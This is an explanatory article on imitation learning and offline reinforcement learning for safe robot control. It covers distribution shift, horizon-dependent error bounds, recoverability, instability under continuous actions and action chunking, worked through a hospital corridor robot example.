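# Learning safe behavior from offline data and imitation, without real-world mistakes

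## What does it mean to learn safe behavior from records alone?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent (a program that controls a robot, a car or a course of treatment) tries actions, receives a numerical score for the results, and shifts toward the actions that scored well. An agent that learns from records uses existing data instead of trying actions itself. Some of these data are demonstrations, which are recordings of a skilled person or program doing the task. Others are logs of what earlier systems did and how it turned out. Researchers call learning from demonstrations imitation learning, and learning from logs offline reinforcement learning. Both appeal for safety reasons because the agent cannot hurt anyone while it learns from a file. A textbook, *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), adds that showing a robot what to do can be easier than programming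 it. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) describes imitation as a core component of training today's large robot models, often in combination with reinforcement learning.

An ordinary reinforcement learning agent learns that an action is bad by taking it. It has to explore, so it takes actions that look poor to see what they do. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) notes that common exploration methods either choose actions at random or treat untried actions optimistically. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) defined certain outcomes in three Atari games as catastrophic and counted how often agents caused them. Agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. Agents that received a heavy penalty for each catastrophe caused far fewer, but the rate never appeared to reach zero, even though in two of the games the penalty was larger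 than any reward they could get by playing. In Pong, this was because the agent kept forgetting that the forbidden zone was bad and had to re-enter it to relearn this.

Mistakes in Pong hurt no one, but a fall could break the motors of the real four-legged robot in *Learning to Walk in the Real World with Minimal Human Effort*. Ha, Xu and colleagues (2020) had to plan around such falls, and each reset took more than 12 seconds, longer than the attempt itself. An earlier system had needed hundreds of human interventions in one training run. Their system limited how far the torso could tilt and alternated walking directions, and it needed no interventions in two runs out of three. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Legged Locomotion* (2022) reports no falls in 45 minutes of real-world practice on an efficient gait and 29 minutes on a narrow one, and fewer than five falls in 28 minutes of learning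 to balance on two legs.

So trial and error on hardware doesn't have to wreck it. But the robot that stayed upright relied on a separate recovery policy, so someone already had a way to keep it from falling. An equivalent safeguard for patients would be hard to provide. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, rule out treating patients with a partly trained policy.

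### A corridor with an open stairwell

Suppose a delivery robot carries parcels down a hospital corridor 100 meters long and three lanes wide. Between meter 40 and meter 60, the right-hand side opens onto a stairwell with no railing. The robot's **state** is its position along and across the corridor. Its **actions** are to go straight, veer left, veer right or stop, and every action except stopping moves it one meter forward. A **policy** is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities over actions, for each state. A **trajectory** is the record of one run from start to end, with its states and actions in order. The **horizon**, H, is the number of steps in a run, which is 100 here.

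The robot earns a **reward** of 1 for each meter of progress, so a full delivery is worth 100. It incurs a **cost** of 1 for each time step in which a wheel hangs over the edge of the stairwell. Sometimes the robot stays upright when this happens, but sometimes it tips and falls down the stairs, which ends the run and probably destroys the robot.

The corridor example resembles cliff walking, a standard reinforcement learning exercise on a grid. In O'Reilly's *Cliff walking example of on-policy and off-policy of TD control*, each move loses the agent 1 point, and stepping off the cliff loses it 100 points and sends it back to the start. The corridor example instead keeps cost separate from reward, so a quick delivery cannot offset a wheel going over the edge. It also has no automatic return to the start, which is closer to the physical situation. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) observe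 in *Physical AI* that a failed attempt can leave a robot where its original plan no longer works.

For some months a porter, called the **expert** or demonstrator, has steered the robot by remote control. On nearly every run, the porter keeps the robot close to the left wall when passing the stairwell.

### Four kinds of access

In the most limited case, the learner has only the porter's recorded runs, with no rewards, no costs, and no one to ask. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) calls this the no-interaction setting. The robot stays in its dock during training, so nothing can go wrong in the corridor.

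The basic method for such data is **behavior cloning**, which treats imitation as supervised learning, the same kind of problem as labeling photographs. The input is the state, and the correct label is the porter's action. Training searches a set of candidate policies for the one whose predictions disagree least, on average, with the recorded actions. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, note that the learner sees only the action the expert chose, not how close the alternatives were. They also stress that plain imitation is meant to reproduce the expert and generally not to do better. The policy can therefore pick up any bad habits the porter has.

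A learner that can also question the porter can learn the right action in states the porter never visited and the recordings therefore lack, such as the right lane at meter 45. Whether asking is safe depends on how the robot got there. In what *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* calls the active setting, the learner queries the expert while it acts. If it acts in the real corridor, a wheel can go over before the answer arrives. Judah, Fern and Dietterich (2012), in *Active Imitation Learning via Reduction to I.I.D. Active Learning*, used a simulator to help select the states and asked the expert about them one at a time, so a question did not require a real robot in a bad spot. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, consider live questioning impractical in many settings because the person has to give quick steering commands without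 seeing them take effect.

Logs with rewards and costs are a different sort of record. They can come from the porter, an older controller, an abandoned prototype, or a mix of these. Whatever produced them is called the **behavior policy**, and the learner often does not know what it was. Training on a log causes no new accidents, but the log may well include past ones. These are useful because a run in which a wheel went over the edge gives information about the stairwell that a hundred careful runs along the left wall do not.

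**Offline reinforcement learning** treats such a log as a fixed set of transitions, each consisting of a state, an action, the reward and the next state. It looks for the policy that would collect the most reward once it acts, without gathering more data. Levine and colleagues distinguish this from off-policy reinforcement learning, a broader term that also covers methods that reuse old data while collecting new data. If the log records costs, the learner can restrict itself to policies whose estimated cost stays under a limit. Offline reinforcement learning can also improve on its data in a way that cloning cannot. If one porter is quick over the first 40 meters and another is careful beside the stairs, a policy can combine the two. To do so, it has to estimate what would have followed from choices nobody made, and a naive learner tends to overestimate how well those choices would turn out.

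Finally, the learner may have a simulator, where the robot can practice going down the stairs a million times for the cost of electricity. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies in simulation for a humanoid robot and a small drone, then ran them on the hardware without further training. They acknowledge that the practical version of their method does not meet some assumptions of their safety theorems.

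A learner can build a simulator from data when none exists. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) did this in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, using 2,541 hours of recorded play of the video game Minecraft. Their agent, Dreamer 4, first learned to predict how the screen would change after each mouse and keyboard action. It then learned to imitate the players, and finally practiced by reinforcement learning entirely inside its own predictions. Over 1,000 hour-long test episodes in the actual game, it made an iron pickaxe 29% of the time. A general vision-language model that the team trained to imitate the same recordings made one 11% of the time. Dreamer 4 also found a diamond in 0.7% of episodes, a task that takes an experienced human about 20 minutes and 24,000 actions.

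That is a real gain from records alone, but the learned model had gaps. A human player could complete only 14 of 16 tasks inside it, and items in the inventory sometimes changed for no reason. A learned model of the corridor with a similar gap might show solid floor where the stairwell is. The robot would practice on that floor without mishap, then make its first mistake on its first real delivery.

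### Three meanings of "safe"

Mestres and colleagues point out that standard reinforcement learning does not guarantee safety during training or after deployment. Learning from records makes training safe, except for any live questioning in the real corridor. Safety after deployment is harder to achieve, and people define it in different ways.

Safe behavior can mean behavior that is as safe as the expert's. Spencer and colleagues describe the aim of imitation as reducing J(π) − J(π*), where J(π) is the learned policy π's average total cost and J(π*) is the expert's. The cost can measure real harm or count the steps on which the learner and the expert would act differently. Matching the expert is the natural standard for imitation because demonstrations provide no other.

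Another meaning is *low expected cost*, where the agent collects as much reward as possible while keeping its average total cost per run below a chosen limit. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) list this among the most popular formulations in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Because the limit applies to the average, individual runs can still exceed it. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which adopts this definition, states that it does not guarantee that every run stays under the limit.

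In the strictest sense, safe behavior means that, with probability 1, no step of any run breaks the rule. Engineers who find this too demanding often use a chance constraint, which caps the probability that a run contains any violation.

Some invented numbers for the corridor show how much these differ. Suppose the hospital sets a limit of 0.01 on expected cost per run, and in 2 of every 1,000 runs the porter lets a wheel go over the edge for one step. Suppose also that this is the true long-run rate.

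| Policy | Runs with a violation, per 1,000 | Steps over the edge, per 1,000 runs | Expected cost per run | As safe as its demonstrator? | Within the 0.01 limit? | No violation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy of the porter | 2 | 2 | 0.002 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Sloppy copy of the porter | 8 | 8 | 0.008 | No | Yes | No |
| Exact copy of a careless porter | 30 | 30 | 0.030 | Yes | No | No |
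| Copy that rarely errs, but then rides the whole edge | 1 | 20 | 0.020 | No | No | No |
| Robot that never leaves the dock | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The sloppy copy is within the hospital's limit even though it is four times as dangerous as the person it learned from. The careless porter's robot is an exact copy, but it exceeds the limit by a factor of three. Even the exact copy of the good porter, at 50 deliveries a day, puts a wheel over the edge about once every ten days. Whether that is acceptable depends on how often the robot then falls down the stairs and who is below when it does.

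The edge-riding policy has violations in fewer runs than any other policy that moves, but it still breaks the limit on expected cost. Wachi and colleagues state that the probability of any violation in a run is at most the expected number of violations, so a limit of 0.01 on expected cost caps the chance of a violation at 1%. The reverse is not true, because one long violation adds as much to the average as twenty brief ones, and Mestres and colleagues warn that the two kinds of constraint are not equivalent.

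The robot that stays in the dock passes every test in the table but delivers nothing. A safety standard therefore needs to be paired with a performance standard, because otherwise the best policy is to do nothing. If the robot were instead judged by how often it disagrees with the porter, it would be the worst imitator in the comparison, because it disagrees at every step.

The strictest standard is also hard to confirm by counting violations in test runs. A policy whose true rate is 3 violations per 1,000 runs will complete 1,000 test runs without a violation about one time in twenty.

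### Why the records and the new runs differ

Each of these standards applies to the new policy's future runs, but the data come from someone else's runs. The difference between the states in the training data and the states the policy encounters in use is called **distribution shift**, and Levine and colleagues regard it as the fundamental challenge of learning from a fixed log.

The porter's recordings contain thousands of states in the corridor's left lane beside the stairwell and almost none in the right lane. Suppose a cloned policy agrees with the porter on 99 of every 100 recorded states. Over 100 steps, it would still make about one wrong move per run. If that move is a veer to the right at meter 42, the robot enters the middle lane, where it has few examples to go on, so its next action is less reliable. Another veer puts it in the right lane, where it has almost none. The 99% was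 an average over the porter's states, so it doesn't guarantee that the robot will act correctly in the right lane. Testing on recordings held back from training would not have revealed the problem, because those are the porter's states too.

Spencer and colleagues describe the same loop in a self-driving car that learns from a human driver. In the recordings, a driver who was braking a moment ago is nearly always still braking, so the car learns to predict each action from the one before. If it brakes once by mistake on the road, that mistake becomes its next input, and it keeps braking. Total error can then grow much faster than the length of the run. But they also found that plain cloning gave excellent results on the benchmarks then in common use, and concluded that those benchmarks were too easy to reveal the problem.

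In offline reinforcement learning the shift is partly deliberate. A cloned policy drifts away from its data by accident, but a policy meant to improve on the logged behavior has to act differently somewhere. Levine and colleagues call the questions this raises counterfactual, such as what would have happened if the robot had cut across the middle lane to save time. Standard supervised learning assumes that new cases resemble the old ones, and acting differently on purpose breaks that assumption. The simplest remedy they mention is to limit how far the learned policy may depart from the behavior policy. In the corridor that means staying near the left wall, where the porter drove. This limits the shift but also the room for improvement, and it doesn't help the robot if a trolley blocks the left lane at meter 50.

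## How do small imitation errors grow over a long run?

In a 1,000-meter corridor, H = 1,000. A better clone than the one above might pick a wrong action only once in 1,000 steps on the porter's states, so its error rate ε is 0.001. Ordinary supervised learning would suggest about one mistake per run, because Hε = 1. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the damage can be much worse, with a bound that grows with the square of the horizon.

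The derivation turns on the first mistake. Let J(π) again be a policy's average total cost per run, with each step costing between 0 and 1, and let ε_t be the chance that the clone disagrees with the expert at step t, measured on the expert's own states. Until its first mistake, the clone has done exactly what the expert would have done, so it is still among familiar states. The chance that the first mistake comes at step t is therefore at most ε_t. After that, the recordings put no limit on how badly the clone behaves, so assume it pays the full cost of 1 on every remaining step, of which there are at most H. Summed over the run, the extra cost is at most H × (ε_1 + … + ε_H). The ε_t average to ε, so their sum is Hε, and

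J(π) ≤ J(π*) + H²ε.

One factor of H comes from the number of chances to make a mistake, and the other from how long the consequences can last. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, point out that the bound is tight, since the extra cost grows quadratically in H on some tasks.

In the long corridor H²ε is 1,000, which is every step of the run, so the bound is no help there. But the expected number of bad steps can be calculated exactly for a simple case. Suppose a low ridge runs along the edge of the left lane, and the robot can bump down over it but can't climb back. Count a step as bad if the robot spends it outside the left lane. The chance that the robot has left the lane by step t is 1 − 0.999^t, which is about 10% at step 100 and 63% at step 1,000. Adding up these chances over the whole run gives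 an average of about 368 bad steps, roughly 75 times the average of 5 for the first 100 steps.

If the floor sloped gently to the left instead of having a ridge, the robot would roll back into its lane after one step. Each mistake would then cause one bad step, and a 1,000-step run would have about one bad step in total.

### What recoverability measures

The robot and its error rate are the same in both corridors. What differs is the price of one wrong action when the expert takes over straight afterwards. The **recoverability** parameter, μ, is the highest such price anywhere in the task. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, write it as the largest value of

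Q_h(x, π*(x)) − Q_h(x, a)

over all states x, actions a and steps h, or 0 if that is larger. Here Q_h(x, a) is the total reward to expect from taking action a in state x at step h and letting the expert act from then on. If each step in the left lane earns 1, then μ is 1,000 in the corridor with the ridge, because even the porter can't rescue a run that left the lane at the first step. On the sloping floor μ is 1. (The name runs backwards: a low value of μ means that the task is easy to recover from.)

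Ross and colleagues prove a better bound for tasks with low μ. In their proof, the learner drives for the first t steps and the porter drives the rest. Moving the handover one step later changes a single decision, which adds at most μ to the total cost, and only if the two disagree. After H such moves, the learner drives the whole way and the total cost has risen by at most μHε. When μ = 1, this bound is linear in the horizon.

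In this second bound, however, ε is the error rate on the states that the learner reaches, which can't be measured from a recording of the porter. If both the ridge and the slope were removed, the porter could steer back from the middle lane in one move, so μ would be small. But the clone has few examples from that lane, so it may still wander until the end of the run. A small μ helps only if the clone has learned to recover from its mistakes, which is why DAgger and similar methods collect the expert's advice on the learner's own states.

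### Fitting whole runs instead of single steps

Foster and colleagues challenged the view, held by many theorists, that the quadratic bound makes learning from recordings inherently worse than learning with a live expert. Instead of taking a per-step error rate as given, they asked how the clone's shortfall depends on n, the number of recorded runs. The shortfall is J(π*) − J(π̂), where J is now expected total reward and π̂ is the clone. Each run's total reward lies between 0 and R. The learner chooses a policy from a set Π, and the theorem assumes **realizability**, meaning that Π contains the expert's policy.

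The older analysis is based on counting mistakes. With n recordings, the clone's per-step error rate is at most about log(|Π|/δ)/n, where |Π| is the number of candidates and δ is the allowed probability that the guarantee fails. Multiplying this rate by RH bounds the shortfall. When every step can earn up to 1, R equals H, so the bound is again quadratic in H.

Foster and colleagues instead analyze cloning with the logarithmic loss (log loss), already common in practice. For each recorded action, the loss is log(1/p), where p is the probability the policy gave to that action. The loss is 0.11 if p is 0.9, and 4.6 if p is 0.01. Probabilities multiply along a run and logarithms turn products into sums, so the total loss measures how likely the policy was to produce the entire sequence of actions. Chance events in the corridor add the same amount for every candidate policy, so they don't affect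 which one is chosen. Minimizing log loss therefore selects the policy that makes the complete recorded runs most probable. Language models learn to predict text with the same objective.

The theorem measures the remaining error with the squared Hellinger distance, D². For each possible trajectory, take the square root of its probability under the clone and under the expert, square the difference, and add up the results. D² is 0 if the two produce the same runs equally often and 2 if they have no run in common. With probability at least 1 − δ, log-loss cloning achieves

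D² ≤ 2 log(|Π|/δ) / n.

If the expert is deterministic, always taking the same action in the same state, the shortfall is at most 4R × D². Combining the two steps gives

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ 8R log(2|Π|/δ) / n,

and H appears nowhere in it.

### Why the horizon drops out

Let ρ be the probability that a run contains at least one step where the clone and the porter would act differently. If they agree at every step, the two runs are identical and earn the same reward. Otherwise, the clone loses at most R, so its expected shortfall is at most R × ρ.

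The chance ρ that the porter and the clone ever disagree during a run is the same whichever of them is driving, because both visit the same states until their first disagreement. Foster and colleagues consider this perhaps the most critical step of the proof, since it lets them move from the porter's states to the clone's without adding error for distribution shift. For a deterministic expert, ρ is at most 4D², so fitting whole runs keeps ρ small.

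The older analysis gives a bound that is looser than necessary by a factor of H because it combines two worst cases that cannot both occur. The per-step error rate can be as high as ρ only if the clone is wrong at nearly every step of the bad runs, but multiplying that rate by H to recover a per-run probability is necessary only if each bad run contains a single mistake.

None of this eliminates the 368 bad steps. A clone with a fixed error rate of 0.001 per step still crosses the ridge in 63% of long runs. The new result limits how often training can produce such a clone. It defines error as the chance of any mistake in the whole run, so the definition already accounts for the run's length. Enough recordings of long runs lower that chance, which requires a lower per-step error rate as runs get longer.

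It can also come back through the size of Π, because log |Π| measures how much the learner has to find out. Foster and colleagues give these rates for deterministic experts, leaving out constants:

| Reward | Parameters shared across steps | Separate parameters for each step |
|---|---|---|
| Total stays within R, however long the run | R log\|Π\| / n | HR log(max\|Π_h\|) / n |
| Up to 1 per step, so R = H | H log\|Π\| / n | H² log(max\|Π_h\|) / n |

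Here Π_h is the set of candidate rules for step h. A policy shares parameters when one rule covers all steps. With separate rules, the learner has to solve H problems from the same n recordings, and the quadratic rate returns. No method can do better for lookup-table policies from recordings alone. Nearly all practical systems share parameters, but this helps only if the shared rule doesn't get more complicated as the run gets longer. The rule "keep to the leftmost free lane" is the same for a corridor of any length, whereas a table with a separate entry for each meter needs more entries when the robot's corridor is longer.

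Mistake-counting can match the log-loss rate if the candidate policies are deterministic and training fits every recorded action perfectly. If training leaves some per-step error, however, the shortfall can again grow with RH. Log loss avoids the factor of H, but its leftover error is a total over the whole run, so keeping it constant on longer runs requires a smaller average error per step.

### Experts who don't always do the same thing

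A real porter sometimes passes a trolley on the left and sometimes on the right, for no visible reason. With such a stochastic expert, a single disagreement no longer proves that the learner made a mistake, because the porter's own choices can differ between repeats of the same run. The learner has to estimate how often the porter makes each choice, which is slower.

Suppose the corridor splits in two at the first meter, and one branch gives a reward of 1 per meter while the other gives nothing. The porter takes the good branch in a little over half of all runs. If the clone underestimates this frequency by γ, it loses γH on average. Estimating a frequency to within γ takes about 1/γ² observations, as in opinion polling. For the clone to come within one meter's reward of the porter, γ must be about 1/H, which takes on the order of H² recordings, or a million for the long corridor.

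Foster and colleagues' general bound has a leading term proportional to the square root of σ² log(|Π|/δ)/n. The variance σ² sums, over the run, how much the porter's random choices affect the final reward. It is 0 for a deterministic expert and can reach H² when a single early choice decides everything. They prove that the number of recordings needed in that case must grow with H², even with shared parameters. If no single choice can raise or lower the reward much, σ² grows only in proportion to H, and so does the number of recordings needed. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) reaches the same H/√n rate for stochastic experts and adds a second error of order H from rounding continuous actions to a finite set, which more recordings do not reduce.

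### Whether asking the expert would help

Foster and colleagues prove that a learner that can question a live expert won't always do better than one that only has recordings. For every n and H, they construct a task with two states, two actions and two candidate policies in which any method, with or without live questions, falls short of the expert by at least a constant times H/n. The bound holds even though the expert is deterministic, the learner may know how the environment behaves, and μ is only 1.

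Suppose that in about one run in n the corridor floor is wet from start to finish, and the porter then drives differently. There is a fair chance that no wet run occurs during training. The robot can't make the floor wet, so being allowed to ask about wet floors as they come up doesn't help until one does. When a wet run does occur, the robot may be wrong at all H steps, even though each error does little harm and the porter could correct it at once.

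No query method beats log-loss cloning on every realizable task, though some do on particular kinds. When each step has its own parameters, questioning the expert live replaces R with μ in the bound, which can reduce the number of demonstrations needed from H² to about H. In another construction, the expert's first move is random and very complicated, but the second move easily repairs any first one. Cloning has to learn the complicated move, while a learner that can ask the expert needs only a handful of runs to learn the repair. An expert that also reports how much each action is worth can help a great deal too, but only when the learner can choose which states to ask about.

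A third construction includes a state that reveals which of the two candidate policies the expert is following. The expert never visits that state, so it doesn't appear in the recordings, and DAgger doesn't direct the learner there either. A learner that deliberately visits it can identify the expert's policy almost immediately. These examples are, by the authors' own account, somewhat contrived. For a robot beside a stairwell, visiting the informative state might also be dangerous.

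### Experiments with longer runs

To test the theory, Foster and colleagues trained imitators on recordings from neural-network experts. They varied the run length H from 50 to 500 in Walker2d, where a simulated stick figure learns to walk by controlling its joints, and in BeamRider, an Atari shooting game. They rescaled the reward so that the expert always earned about 1. The imitator's shortfall hardly changed with H on Walker2d. It shrank slightly on BeamRider, possibly because a longer recording contains more examples.

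In two other tasks, the imitator did worse on longer runs. The decline was slight in a driving game much like the corridor, where a car changes lanes to avoid obstacles. In the text task, a small GPT-2 language model had to close a string of brackets in the right order, and the shortfall clearly rose with length. Foster and colleagues attribute this to the expert, which needs a more complex network to handle longer strings. The size of the expert's weights did grow with H, much more than in the driving game. That fits the theory, but weight size is a rough proxy for how hard a policy is to learn.

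Policies trained with log loss and squared error performed similarly on Walker2d and in the driving game. But during a Walker2d training run with log loss, the loss on held-back recordings tracked how well the policy walked. With squared error, some policies had nearly the same held-back loss but differed greatly in how well they walked. Testing on the expert's states is thus more informative with a loss that heavily penalizes confident mistakes.

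The experiments are good evidence that long runs alone don't make cloning fail. But each imitator had the same network architecture as its expert, which guaranteed realizability, meaning that the imitator could represent the expert's policy. There is no such guarantee when the expert is a human, such as a porter, whose architecture nobody knows. The tests also measured average reward, which would barely change if one run in a million ended in disaster.

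### The price of a rare catastrophe

For the robot at the stairwell, the average number of bad steps matters less than whether it falls. Give a run a reward of 1 if there is no fall and 0 if there is. Then R = 1, and the shortfall is exactly the risk that cloning adds to the porter's own. To keep the added risk below a level q, the bound for deterministic experts requires

n ≥ 8 log(2|Π|/δ) / q

recorded runs. With δ = 0.05, so that the guarantee holds with 95% confidence, the numbers come out as follows.

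| Candidate policies | Runs for an added risk of 1 in 100 | Runs for an added risk of 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3,500 | 35 million |
| 1,000 | 8,500 | 85 million |
| Every lookup table for the 100-meter corridor (300 states, 4 actions) | 340,000 | 3.4 billion |
| Every setting of a network with a million 16-bit weights | 8.9 billion | 89 trillion |

At 50 deliveries a day, collecting 8,500 recordings takes less than six months, but an added risk of 1 in 100 per delivery means an extra fall every other day. A hospital might accept an added risk of one in a million, which means an extra fall about every 55 years. However, collecting the 85 million recordings for that would take more than 4,600 years.

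The last row mostly shows how crude the count is. The count treats every setting of the weights as a separate candidate, although many of them behave alike, and real networks learn from far fewer examples. The dependence on 1/q is harder to dismiss. Suppose a hazard turns up in one run in a million, and the robot falls unless it has learned the porter's response. Even with only two candidates to choose between, it takes about 3 million recordings, or 164 years of deliveries, to have a 95% chance of seeing the hazard at least once. If the hazard isn't in the recordings, a better loss function can't supply the missing example, so someone has to stage the hazard or write a rule for it.

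The length of the run matters little. With shared parameters, the bound is the same for a 1,000-meter corridor as for a 100-meter one, because a robot can fall down the stairs only once per run. Randomness in the porter's driving may also do little harm. If the robot falls with probability p when the porter drives it, σ² is at most p, so the slow term in the bound for stochastic experts is small when the porter is very safe.

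These figures depend on assumptions that could easily fail in a hospital. Realizability fails if the porter listens for footsteps on the stairs and the robot has no microphone, because no candidate policy can then match the porter, however many recordings there are. Foster and colleagues show that when even the best candidate has some per-step error, the penalty under mistake-counting is again RH times that error. Log loss keeps its horizon-free bound only under a stricter measure of how well the best candidate fits whole runs. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) mentions a later estimator that learns from recordings without needing realizability. *To Distill or Decide?* (Song, Rohatgi and colleagues, 2025) studies experts that see more than their imitators. Its bound on the unavoidable gap adds up the imitator's uncertainty over every step, so it depends on the horizon again.

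When the set of candidates is infinite, a finer measure also has to replace the simple count. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) finds that for flexible continuous-action policies, this measure can make the log-loss guarantee considerably weaker, and in physical control, errors can grow exponentially with the horizon.

The theorem also assumes a clean expert, meaning that the recorded actions are the ones the porter meant to take. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) treats this as the special case of zero noise. The environment must also stay the same between recording and use. If the hospital moves the stairwell to the left side of the corridor, a perfect copy of the porter's old driving will take the robot along the stairwell's edge.

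## Why can errors grow faster in physical control, and what data prevents it?

The horizon-free guarantee for cloning requires the robot to match the porter's actions exactly on most runs, which is possible when there are only four actions. A robot with a steering wheel chooses from a continuous range of angles, and where the porter turns 3.2 degrees, the clone may turn 3.2001. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) illustrates the problem with a curve that a learner has to reconstruct from n exact points. The typical error can shrink to about 1/n, but the chance of getting a new point exactly right can stay at zero for every n. If any difference counts as a mistake, such a clone is wrong at every step, and bounds based on counting mistakes are useless. The clone's performance depends instead on how the robot's motion changes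 a small error over time.

### Deviations that grow and deviations that fade

Suppose the robot is one millimeter to the side of the porter's path, and each step multiplies this deviation by 1.1. The deviation passes one meter after 73 steps and reaches about 13.8 meters after 100. If each step multiplies it by 0.9 instead, less than a ten-thousandth of a millimeter is left after 100 steps. Even if the clone adds another millimeter to the same side at every step, it ends up at most a centimeter off with a multiplier of 0.9. With 1.1, it would be about 138 meters off after 100 steps.

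A system is **stable** if the effects of disturbances fade. Simchowitz and colleagues use a strong form of this. Take two runs of the same system, with states x and x′ and actions u and u′. After t steps, the distance between them must be at most

Cρ^t |x_1 − x′_1| + C × (the sum over steps k of ρ^(t−k) |u_k − u′_k|),

where C is at least 1 and ρ is between 0 and 1. Every past difference, whether in the starting state or in an action, shrinks by the factor ρ at each step.

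A system that meets this condition without anyone correcting it is stable in open loop, like the robot on the floor that slopes gently back into its lane. A broom balanced on a palm is stable only in closed loop, because someone has to keep watching it and reacting.

### Two robots that look the same in the recordings

Imitating an expert can be dangerous even when the robot is stable both by itself and under the expert's control. Simchowitz and colleagues prove this for smooth, deterministic experts and what they call simple imitators, whose policies react smoothly to the current state alone and add the same randomness, if any, in every state. In their setting, the learner doesn't know how the robot responds to its actions.

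They construct a family of tasks in which ordinary supervised learning works well. With n recorded runs, the error on the expert's own states shrinks in proportion to ε_n = n^(−s/k), where k is the number of inputs to the function being learned and s measures its smoothness. But for any method that returns a simple policy, at least one task in the family makes the policy's extra cost at least a constant times

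1.05^H × ε_n,

up to a cap that depends on how sharply the policy may react. The factor 1.05^H is about 131 for a run of 100 steps and more than 2 million for 300. If ε_n shrinks like 1/n, doubling the number of recordings pays for only 14 more steps. Nor are rare disasters responsible for the average, because costs of this size occur with a fixed probability however long the run.

The proof uses two robots, A and B, that look the same in the recordings. In the simplest version, the state has two coordinates, here called drift and sway. Some of the expert's runs start with sway but no drift. The others start with a difficult move that leaves the expert with neither drift nor sway. The clone gets that move slightly wrong and ends up with a little drift, and none of the recordings show how to correct it.

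Without steering, both robots would settle down. On robot A, drift alone would grow by 12.5% per step, but it also sets off sway, which pushes it back. The expert's steering cancels the effect of sway on drift. The recordings show this, so a faithful clone does the same. This removes what kept robot A stable, so the clone must correct the drift itself. If its correction is a times the drift, each step multiplies the drift by 1.125 + a on robot A and by −0.969 + a on robot B, where the minus sign means the drift changes sides. To be stable, robot A needs a below −0.125 and robot B needs a above −0.031, so no single value works for both. The best compromise increases the size of the drift by about 4.7% per step on either robot, or 98-fold over 100 steps.

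Doing nothing would be safe on both robots, but it would imitate the expert poorly. If we knew which robot we had, we could also avoid the problem by restricting the learner to policies that keep that robot stable.

In simulations of a task built on this pair, the clone's error on held-back recordings fell during training, but the clone strayed further from the expert's path when it controlled the robot. Random steering kept the robot closer to that path than any learned policy did, because the robot's own stability damped the noise.

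### Why rewards and cleverer methods don't solve it

The lower bound for cloning also applies to offline reinforcement learning on expert runs. This method also uses rewards and costs, but they don't help the learner tell the two robots apart, because both robots have the same cost function and every expert run costs exactly 0. A learner could identify the robot from a log that included runs with drift. Simchowitz and colleagues leave open how much of this data it would need.

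More complicated policies can sometimes avoid this rapid error growth. Suppose drift is the only coordinate and the learner knows the size of the right correction but not its direction. It can try each direction in turn, and one of them will cancel the drift. This requires memory, state-dependent randomness, or very abrupt reactions, all of which the definition of a simple policy excludes.

If the robot may be unstable by itself, no method that learns only from expert runs can succeed on every task. Simchowitz and colleagues prove a lower bound on the error proportional to 2^H × ε_n, up to a constant cap, for any learning method and any policy, including random policies and policies with memory. A deviation of one millionth that doubles at every step grows to about 1 after 20 steps. The bound holds even though the expert keeps the robot stable in these tasks. The construction requires a state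 with at least 43 dimensions for a run of 100 steps, which many robots with cameras and joints exceed. Like the bound for stable robots, this is a worst case, so cloning may still work on many actual robots.

Simchowitz and colleagues show that plain cloning regains a guarantee, even on a robot that is unstable by itself, if the expert's states are spread out around its usual path. The expert must keep the robot stable, both policies must be smooth and deterministic, and the clone's error on the data must already be below a threshold. The clone's error in use is then at most proportional to H times its error on the data, plus a term for states near the boundary of the region the data covers. A porter who wobbles a little shows how to correct drift, so the learner no longer has to guess a, but a very good porter may never wobble enough to provide this data.

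### Acting without looking

Many robot policies already use **action chunking**, in which the policy observes the state once, predicts a short sequence of actions and executes several of them before observing again. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* gives conditions under which this prevents errors from growing exponentially. The robot must be stable by itself, and the policy must not react too sharply. The policy must also keep some model of the robot stable, though that model may be wrong. The executed sequence must exceed a minimum length, which grows only with the logarithm of the stability constants. The total squared deviation from the expert's run is then at most a constant times the squared error on the expert's states, regardless of the run's length.

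Chunking works because it makes the clone react less often, and a clone that reacts wrongly to drift does harm each time it reacts. Suppose each reaction doubles the deviation, while leaving the robot alone shrinks the deviation by 10% per step. If the clone reacts at every step, the deviation keeps doubling. If it reacts once and then leaves the robot alone for eight steps, the deviation ends at 2 × 0.9⁸, or about 86% of its original size.

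The paper's experiments support the condition on stability. In a simulated task where a robot arm hangs up a tool, success rose sharply when the policy executed slightly longer sequences of actions, called chunks, and executing them mattered more than predicting them. Very long chunks reduced success, since executing 32 actions meant going about a second and a half without new observations. The policy chose positions for the arm's hand, and a fast low-level controller moved the hand there, which made the system stable. HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, has no such controller, and chunking failed badly on it.

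Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* that chunking usually helps for a different reason. Human demonstrators use memory, but many robot policies see only the last one or two camera frames. If a porter demonstrating a task pauses at a door for five seconds, a robot copying the pause sees the same picture throughout and can't tell when to move on. With chunking, the robot commits to a long sequence of actions, which carries it through the pause.

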